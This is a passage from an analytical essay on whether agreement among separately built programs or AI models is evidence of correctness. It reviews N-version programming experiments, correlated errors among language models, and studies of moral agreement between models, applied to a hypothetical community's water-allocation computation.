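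A realistic pair of methods might share some hard questions and differ on others. Suppose 10% of questions are hard for each method, and half of those are hard for both. The probability that both methods fail is then about 0.013. That is roughly half the rate for two versions built by the same method, but nearly four times the rate under independence. Almost all of these joint failures are on the questions that are hard for both methods. To match the rate under independence, the two methods could share only a tenth of their hard questions.

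The members should therefore give agreement different weight on different questions. If the version based on records and the version based on reasons both conclude that the members would protect the eels, their agreement offers some reassurance, because the two methods would probably err in different ways. The members have much less reason to be reassured if both versions conclude that the valley should hold a thousand households, even if the two teams have never met.

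## Experiments with independently written programs

Researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs when the right outputs are known, which nobody can do for two versions of the water computation. Much of that work builds on Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs. They published enough data for readers to calculate how strongly agreement between the programs would have indicated a correct output.

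### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the interceptor program in Pascal from the same specification. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another but let them consult any books, since separate companies might also use the same books. If a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the experimenters emailed the answer to every student.

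Each student had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and the finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran the 27 programs on a million more tests, using fifteen computers intermittently from May to September 1984. They estimate that a working system would take about twenty years to encounter a million unusual events if one occurred every ten minutes.

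The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. The worst failed 9,656 tests, just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. (Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* recalculates this as 127.) Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Knight and Leveson's *z* statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts, was 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

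| Versions failing on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Students who had never met wrote programs that failed on the same tests. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed.

These counts imply that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million on average, some 36 times the 0.4 or so expected if failures were independent. Someone who ran two versions and trusted whatever they agreed on would therefore have accepted a wrong output on at most about 13 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for someone who ran a single version. Agreement was far weaker evidence of correctness than independence would suggest, but it was still strong. Because no more than eight versions ever failed on the same test, a majority of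 all 27 would have been right on every test.

Smaller majorities did less well. Littlewood and colleagues calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions reduces failures by a factor of about 19 compared with a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst version, which accounted for half of all the failures. Without that version, the factor is 11.

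### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which occurred in more than one program. They describe two of these shared faults.

Several launch conditions require the program to compare angles, but four programmers compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. The cosines of half a degree and one degree are 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a program that compares cosines to three decimal places treats these angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions.

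Another condition tests whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is zero if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault to an incomplete analysis of the cases. They did not blame the specification for these or any other shared faults they had found. An earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities, and they had rewritten it. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits the idea that difficulty varies from one input to another. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch a programmer's personal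 slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, testing would improve the programs, but they would share a larger proportion of their remaining faults.

Some versions failed on the same unusual inputs without sharing any obvious mistake, and their faults could be in quite different parts of the program. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have made such faults much rarer.

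### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, thought a better-run project would have had a different result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly objected to the quality of the programming. Avizienis called it a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers", and conjectured that his own rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as he had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in any of his group's experiments with available failure rates. Experience didn't seem to prevent coincident failures. Faults in a program by a participant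 with more than ten years of professional scientific programming caused failures that coincided with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

Joseph also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 tests only checked that each version was fit to enter the experiment. They cited a later study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

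The critics said that their experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had tested whether those programs failed independently, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also thought the six programs had little room to differ. The flight-control specification was 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, whereas the interceptor specification was six pages and left the method to the programmer.

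Kelly also cited the Project on Diverse Software as a case where independence had held. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor, and comparing the versions revealed no faults in the teams' own design work. All the faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five appeared in only one version, but two appeared in a pair of versions, so the result gives little reassurance about errors in the specification.

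I think Knight and Leveson had the better argument on the question they had asked, whether programs built separately are guaranteed to fail independently. They never claimed that their result would hold for every program, and their critics produced no statistical test with the opposite result. But Joseph's point about the definition of failure matters more for idealized values than it did for missiles, so it deserves more attention.

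Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failing whenever most of its versions failed, even though it would give a wrong result only if their errors were similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, since it was supposed to produce an answer. Otherwise, a program that always gave up would count as perfectly reliable. They were clearly right about an aircraft that must keep flying. But the farming community can pause when its versions disagree, so it most needs to worry about matching wrong answers, and these experiments mostly counted coincident failures, whether or not the wrong answers matched.

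### Later experiments with people

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985, in which twenty teams from four universities each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might be faulty. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, who included Kelly and Knight, reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion as they had.

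Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a majority vote among three of these programs reduced failures by a factor of 64 in one sensor state but only 2 in another. In the simplest state, where no sensor had failed before or during the test, a single program failed on about 73 tests in a million and a majority of three failed on about 17. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on at most one test in sixty million. A community that measured the benefit of agreement on one kind of question could therefore be badly wrong about its benefit on another.

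Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, used Knight and Leveson's data to compare three ordinary programs with one excellent program, supposing a company could afford either option. He concluded that the three would be more reliable, even though their failures are correlated, and that their advantage would probably grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues objected that the NASA data suggested the opposite about how the advantage would change. Hatton's comparison also assumes that extra effort on one program improves it only to a limited extent. For idealized values, the equivalent of that extra effort might be spending the money for two more teams on interviewing the tenants, which could easily be a better use of it.

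The most favourable evidence comes from a 2002 experiment in Hong Kong, which Cai, Lyu and Vouk describe in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu was one of Knight and Leveson's critics. In the experiment, 34 teams of four undergraduates wrote the NASA sensor program, using a corrected specification and a different programming language. After the programs had passed about 1,200 acceptance tests, 30 made no errors on another 100,000. The other four failed 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 times, and two of them failed together on only 57 tests.

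If the versions failed independently, those failure rates would imply about 63 coincident failures, which is roughly the observed total, but the counts for individual pairs do not match what independence predicts. The versions with 618 and 1,351 failures failed together 25 times, when about 8 would be expected. The versions with 618 and 2,760 failures never failed together, when about 17 would be expected. In the second pair, this was because one version failed only in exceptional states of the system, while the other failed mostly in more normal ones, a difference the teams had not planned.

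Cai and colleagues estimated that voting among three versions would reduce failures by a factor of about 15,000, which seems much too high. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible groups of three, as if each one affected only one group. But any two versions that fail together belong to 32 groups of three and can outvote the third member in each. Correcting for this lowers the factor to about 456, which is still a large improvement.

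The faults that the acceptance tests caught are less encouraging. Thirteen of the 34 teams made the same kind of error in setting the display, the easiest part of the program. Cai and colleagues think programmers tend to neglect easy parts, so even an easy question can produce shared errors. Four of the Hong Kong teams also forgot to trim the sensor readings to twelve bits, as had eleven of the twenty NASA teams seventeen years earlier. If the NASA researchers had relied on comparing the versions with one another, the majority with this fault could have outvoted the versions without it. They caught the fault because they had correct outputs to compare with.

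### AI agents write the same program

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with software for writing and running programs. Each of 23 models attempted the task in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Each agent received the 1980s specification word for word, along with fifteen examples and a function for comparing numbers. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million more.

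The typical agent did better than the typical student. Of the agents' 48 versions, 27 never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the student versions failed, but the original table shows 21.) But two or more of the agents' versions failed together on 429 tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently.

The published counts imply that 18 versions all failed on the same 419 of those 429 tests, and that one other pair failed together on the remaining ten. Failures on the 419 tests occurred in all three languages. When one of the agents' versions failed a test, another chosen at random also failed it about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for the students' versions.

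One geometrical mistake caused most of the trouble. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires the smallest circle that contains all three, called the minimum enclosing circle. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle whose angles are all less than 90 degrees, but otherwise the circumcircle can be much too big. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the condition allows a radius of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

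A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles, which mattered only when two numbers were almost equal. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since a competent reader can work out which circle it requires. So even a clear specification did not prevent a large group of agents from substituting an easier calculation.

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, counting a group as failing whenever at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. It is useful, but the average overstates the benefit, because about four-fifths of the reduction came from outvoting one very bad version when it failed alone. That version failed 10,469 times, more than all the others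 put together. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million tests.

They also report that 11,844 groups of three never failed. A group that includes two flawless versions can't fail, since those two always outvote the third. With 27 flawless versions and 21 flawed ones, the number of such groups is

C(27,2) × 21 + C(27,3) = 351 × 21 + 2,925 = 10,296,

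where C(27,2) is the number of ways to choose two versions from 27. Voting therefore had to correct overlapping sets of flawed versions in only 7,000 groups, and it removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%.

### Mixing models and mixing languages

An experiment with one specification can't show whether the problem is general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest on about thirty tests per problem.

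On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On inputs chosen to be extreme or awkward, the average was 72%. Part of this dependence may arise because the method treats all tests of one kind as equally likely to cause a failure, when some are harder than others.

Majority voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single solution was right on every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority of five was right 91% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced. For instance, if independence would have raised reliability from 88% to about 95%, a rise to 91% is three of the seven points, or 0.43. Their overall figures were 0.43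 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so using five versions instead of three barely increased the share of the expected gain that voting achieved.

| How the versions were chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All with the same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
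| With different styles of instruction | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Varying the language helped less, and asking one model to be unconventional helped much less than asking another model. The choice of models also mattered a great deal. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least related, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Some pairs of weak models achieved almost nothing, and one pair did slightly worse with five versions than a single version would have.

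Even so, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS was right on 98% of the problems for which its solutions passed the basic tests, while the best combination reached 97%. A community with one clearly superior version might do better to trust it than to let weaker versions outvote it. But the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the answers, and the community would have to guess. It could also still use the weaker versions to decide when to pause.

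The twelve models did not include the largest ones available when the study began, and the stronger models among the twelve had more distinctive failures. Newer models might therefore fail in less similar ways. But they might also have fewer simple faults and fail mainly on the awkward inputs, where the correlations were highest.

### Coincident failures and matching wrong answers

All these experiments counted how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. Their figures therefore overstate how often comparing the answers would have missed an error, by an amount that depends on the fault.

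Four programmers made the cosine mistake, and each version failed dozens of times because of it, but more than one failed on the same test only eight times. The overlap was small because whether a borderline comparison went wrong depended on the details of each program's arithmetic. Comparing two of these versions would therefore have revealed the error on nearly all the affected tests. The forgotten 180-degree case also affected versions differently. It made one version fail 231 times and another only 37, always on tests where the first failed too, so on 194 tests the fault showed up in only one of the two.

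Nogueira and colleagues found the same thing when they read about 650 faulty solutions. One problem was to determine whether matching values on a grid can be connected. Thirty-four partly correct solutions failed in sixteen different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. On another problem, many solutions used a slow method and ran out of time on large inputs. Because they returned no answers, their shared failure could not have been mistaken for agreement.

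The circumcircle mistake is more dangerous. It replaces the right problem with another that also has an exact answer, so every program that solves the wrong problem correctly will get the same answer. The condition is also either true or false, so two wrong answers must match. The published figures do not show how often all 241 results matched, but if the versions with this mistake had no other fault, they would have agreed on every result.

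There is some evidence that the student programs often gave matching wrong answers as well. A critic suggested that Knight and Leveson take a separate majority vote on each of the 241 results instead of comparing whole sets. Two bad versions can then outvote a good one only if both are wrong about the same result, and because each result is true or false, they must give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson report that the revote gave the same outcome as before. This suggests that versions that failed together usually had at least one wrong result in common. They may still have differed on others, in which case comparing the whole output would have revealed a disagreement. The community would be safer comparing everything its versions produce, including the reasons and intermediate figures, than comparing only the number of the winning proposal.

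### What carries over to idealized values

Teams in the water case could make a mistake like using the circumcircle. Under the specification, they must work out what the members would choose after years of informed reflection, but it is much easier to work out what the members would choose today if somebody told them the facts. The answers are the same on many questions, just as the two circles are the same for many triangles. Three teams could separately make this substitution, do every later step correctly, and agree on the wrong proposal whenever the extra years of reflection would have changed the members' minds.

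Testing on a few questions with known answers might not reveal the mistake. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a tester would need about 7,000 such tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. The community would do better to look for cases where the substitution should matter, such as a belief that people in similar communities have abandoned only after long discussion.

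The experiments also support combining methods that differ in substance. Changing the programming language left the 419 shared failures in place, but changing the model helped somewhat. For the water computation, rewriting the same simulation in another language would probably add much less than using interviews instead of the minutes.

Knight and Leveson's numbers can't be applied directly to computations of idealized values. Their versions failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but that ratio depends on how rarely each version fails. If two versions are each wrong on 20% of questions, both would be wrong on 4% if their failures were independent. They can't both be wrong on more than 20%, so the ratio can't exceed five. At a ratio of five, the versions always fail together and the second is useless, even though the ratio is half of Knight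 and Leveson's.

The programs were also unusually good, partly because the experimenters had an answer key and used it to reject weak programs before the main tests, including nearly a third of the agents' attempts and two-fifths of the contest solutions. Nogueira and colleagues also left out 824 problems as too difficult and six because they had more than one valid output. A community that wants to know how to compensate the tenants still needs an answer, even if most versions would get the question wrong or it has two right answers.

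The tasks were small and exact. The student programs ran to at most about a thousand lines, and every test had one right output. The experiments are therefore good evidence about faithful execution, and their results are fairly encouraging, since agreement greatly reduced errors even when failures were correlated. They offer much less evidence about adequate specification, because the experimenters treated the specification as correct. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their reference program might share an undetected fault with all 27 versions, though they thought it very unlikely. Such a fault is quite likely in the water computation. If the specification left out the tenants, a reference program that followed it would leave them out too, and would mark all three teams' versions correct.

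## Shared training data and common error in AI models

Three teams building the water computation today would probably each start from a large language model, since little else can read decades of minutes and letters and predict how a farmer would respond to an argument she has never heard. They might choose models from three different companies and count the versions as separately constructed. Although the companies compete and keep secrets from one another, their models often make the same mistakes and probably learned from much of the same material.

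### How models come to err alike

Developers train a language model in two stages, and either stage can give two models the same error. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model to give answers that people rate highly and to refuse harmful requests.

Suppose a thousand web pages say that the owner of a spring may do as he likes with the water, and three pages mention the law that forbids it. A model that predicts those pages well has probably learned the mistake, whatever its architecture. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, write that public documentation doesn't permit a precise comparison of the text used to train the leading commercial models, but they consider substantial overlap a reasonable expectation.

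Some models are also trained on text written by other models. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca could therefore inherit the OpenAI model's mistakes, even though it was built on another company's model. Developers can also train on model outputs by accident, because the web now contains a great deal of text written by models. It is well documented that some developers train on other models' outputs, but how many of the errors in commercial models come from this is unknown.

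The effect of similar human feedback is even harder to document. Companies will probably reward the same behaviour if their raters like the same answers and they fear the same scandals. Neuman and colleagues think the models they studied plausibly got their caution and politeness from post-training and their knowledge of philosophy from pre-training. They call this an inference, because nobody outside the companies can run one stage without the other.

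A shared base model is the easiest source of common error to check for, since developers of open models usually name the model they started from. Two teams that adapt the same base model start with the same errors and keep any that their own training doesn't remove.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurements, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Most of the experiments on separately written programs did not count matching wrong answers.

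Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random choice would give 13%, but the average was 42%. Having more options therefore makes matching wrong answers less common, but by much less than if models erred at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

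Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence of correctness when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are both wrong on 10%. They are then both right on 70%. If their wrong answers match a third of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the figure falls to 92%. If the models failed independently and their wrong answers were random, it would be 98%.

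Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict when two models will give the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate at which wrong answers matched, and having the same base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. The Helm estimates are that two models from different companies will match on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with about 52% if each is one standard deviation less accurate.

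Stronger models may share more errors for several reasons. Weak models often guess, and guesses seldom match. A strong model guesses less, so more of its remaining errors come from something it learned, which other strong models may have learned too. Strong models have also stopped missing the easier questions, and those they still miss may contain an unusually tempting wrong option. A third possibility is that the answer key is wrong, in which case two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and the best models will do this most often. The published estimates don't separate these explanations, and only the first two would worry the farming community. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each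 option.

Some pairs of models from different companies make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and on 99.9% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A community that compared them would have found almost perfect agreement but learned no more than it could have from one of them.

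Kim and colleagues also tried a task with no clear right answer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. Two models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation probably overstates the models' shared error. If the human rater marked one résumé too low, every model's rating of it will look too high, even if the models have nothing else in common.

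### One model agreeing with itself

A team can also ask a single model the same question many times and trust its most common answer. Like rerunning any version, this removes only random error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how reliably such self-agreement indicates a correct answer. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course put questions to three models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, taking 50 samples per question and 265,000 in all. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

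In all the comparisons, answers that a model gave more consistently were more often right, but the relationship was weak. It was weakest for gpt-4.1, the largest of the three models. On 77% of GPQA results, at least four-fifths of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on about 52% of all GPQA results, so strong agreement barely improved the odds of a correct answer. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was wrong about as often overall on the same questions, but only 36% of the answers on which its samples strongly agreed were wrong. That share fell to 28% when the model was told to reason step by step.

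gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. Ding suggests that post-training may be partly responsible, because it can concentrate a model's answers on one option without making that option more likely to be right, but doesn't identify the cause. The models date from 2025, and Ding didn't study models trained to reason at length, so these error rates don't describe the best current systems.

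Some of the models' consistency came from the position of the answer options and had nothing to do with science. The models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. If the three teams list the eleven proposals in the same order, some of their agreement on the seventh could come from its place in the list. They can easily check this by shuffling the proposals.

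### Different models agreeing

Ding also did a small comparison of models from different developers, using 46 GPQA questions. Gpt-4.1 and the smallest of three Claude models, made by Anthropic, both got 15 questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance alone would produce about five matches. The middle Claude model gave the same wrong answer as gpt-4.1 on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. The largest did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

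Ding concludes, fairly, that agreement across developers doesn't certify an answer, but it was still some evidence of correctness here. gpt-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on between 48% and 63% of the questions. So when it agreed with either of the two smaller Claude models, the shared answer was wrong between about a third and just under half of the time, somewhat less often than gpt-4.1 was wrong overall. The sample is small, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

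In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested fifteen models from twelve developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. One model, from NVIDIA, is built on Meta's Llama. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

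In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and was about ten points better than their average of 75%. They conclude that voting doesn't help, but this holds only for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so it achieved roughly two-fifths of the gain expected from independent errors. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar proportion when models wrote programs.

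Unanimous answers were more accurate than the vote. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. Even if they chose the same wrong option on all five, unanimous answers were right 95% of the time. But at least two-thirds of the questions had no unanimous answer, and those were presumably the harder ones.

The five failures had ordinary causes. One question depended on a resolution that the models hadn't been shown, and two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid in favour of a more concrete option. The other two were ambiguous or depended on a disputed doctrine. All fifteen versions of the water computation could fail in the same way if none of them had access to the agreement that settled an old dispute over the canal.

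Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability rather than company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they measured agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they have nothing else in common. Measures that count only errors, like the one Kim and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

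The community would like to know before choosing its models which ones are likely to err together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this without an answer key or any knowledge of how the models were made. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses to each, and compared the responses with a file-compression program. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. The distance between texts *x* and *y* is

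[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C(x) is the compressed size of *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined. If two texts take 100 and 120 bytes separately, their distance is 0.83 if they take 200 together and 0.33 if they take 140. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from versions of the texts with the characters shuffled, since that part reflects only which characters a model uses and how often.

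The remaining distance between two models predicted how often they gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, more distant models shared fewer errors, after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in what their responses meant. The chance-corrected rate of shared error was about half as high for the most distant pairs as for the closest. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors, so two models whose responses seem quite different to a reader can still make the same mistakes.

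The average correlation was only −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, though it was stronger on two of the hardest benchmarks. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing distant models improves a vote. Their measure compares what models write, so any difference in the underlying process is an inference.

### Moral questions

Researchers can measure whether models agree with one another or with people on a moral question, but they have no answer key for checking who is right. Some of their results look like convergence and others like divergence.

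Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They used the choices to estimate each model's utility for each outcome, then compared utilities across models. More capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping pre-training data explains this similarity.

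Noise may explain part of the trend. In the same experiments, weaker models chose less consistently, and this noise makes similar models look less alike. Suppose the underlying preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If noise makes up half the variation in each set of measured utilities, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. If it makes up only 5%, the measured correlation will be 0.76. Models could therefore seem to converge just because researchers can measure the preferences of larger ones more precisely.

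There is also little reason to trust the preferences themselves. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If other models made the same trade, few people would take that as evidence that it was right.

Neuman and colleagues asked eight models about their principles and gave them five classic dilemmas. All eight ranked care and fairness as the top two of five kinds of moral concern, and purity last. All eight also said that a man called Heinz may steal a drug to save his wife's life when he can't afford to buy it. But when they had to leave one of nine people out of a lifeboat, four left out the artist, three the grandmother and one the sailor. Neuman and colleagues note that the Heinz story strongly directs sympathy towards Heinz, and that famous dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries. The lifeboat dilemma may therefore be a better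 guide to how far models agree on a question the community hasn't settled.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 to 4 and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and for almost every developer, the ratings of larger and newer models were further from the human average. This seems at first to be the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues found.

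But these models moved away from people in mostly the same direction, judging disloyalty and disobedience less severely than people did, and cruelty and unfairness more severely. Suppose people rate a betrayal 2.5 on average, and two small models rate it 2.2 and 2.6. If their successors rate it 1.4 and 1.5, the models have moved further from people and closer to each other. So Kirgis's result is compatible with convergence among models, although his data also show lasting differences between developers.

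In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models to judge the same dilemmas in six languages. For one collection of dilemmas, they scored the models' judgments against those of native speakers of each language on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. But the reasons the best model gave for its judgments were fairly similar across languages. It reasoned mainly from consequences in five languages and from duty in Hindi. Another model classified these reasons, and a human expert checked a sample of 40.

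All four studies elicit the models' own verdicts, but a version of the water computation has to predict other people's. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this. It used two international surveys to check whether models could tell how acceptable people in dozens of countries find things like divorce or cheating on taxes. On one survey, the correlation was 0.57 for a model called Gemma and −0.60 for the much larger Llama 2.

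| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Models' preferences with one another | More similar in more capable models |
| Neuman and colleagues | Eight models' principles and choices | Similar principles, some different choices |
| Kirgis | Models' ratings with Americans' ratings | Further apart in more capable models |
| Farid and colleagues | The same models in six languages | Different judgments, similar reasons |
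| Mohammadi and colleagues | Models' predictions with survey answers | Good for some models, worse than useless for others |

The studies measure different things, so they can all be right. Together they suggest that strong models from different companies will often agree about a moral question asked in English, and that the answer they agree on may differ from what the people concerned think.

This could affect the water computation even though its task is prediction. A model that gives little weight to loyalty may expect a farmer to give up his grandfather's orchard once he has thought about it. If all three versions share this bias, they will agree about the orchard and may all be wrong. Asking the farmer today wouldn't settle whether they are, and the bias could produce the same output as a correct prediction that he would outgrow his attachment.

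### Four explanations of moral agreement

Suppose models from five companies all give the answer that households with small children should get water first in a drought. They might agree because they were trained on the same text, or because similar post-training led them to the same answer. They might also agree because nearly everyone who has written about droughts cared about children, so any large body of text would have led to this answer. Or they might agree because the claim is true and their methods respond to its truth.

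Comparing present-day models can't separate these explanations, because the models share training text, post-training and human authors. Models trained on collections of text that don't overlap would help.

| Explanation | Prediction for models trained on disjoint corpora |
|---|---|
| Common text | They agree much less than present models do |
| Common post-training | They agree much less, until they receive the same post-training |
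| Common human values | They agree where the societies that wrote the text agreed, including on shared mistakes |
| Moral truth | They also agree on some points where those societies disagreed or were all mistaken |

If the community only wants to know what its members would value, common human values would be a good reason for agreement, as long as the members hold them too. Only the last explanation would meet Williams's condition for moral truth.

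The last two explanations are hard to tell apart even with ideal data. If two models were trained on text from two slaveholding societies that had no contact, and both condemned slavery after a long period of simulated reflection, shared text couldn't explain the agreement. But both societies may have taught people to treat others as they would wish to be treated, and applying that rule consistently would lead to the same conclusion whether or not there are moral truths. Street would add that evolution may explain why both societies had the rule.

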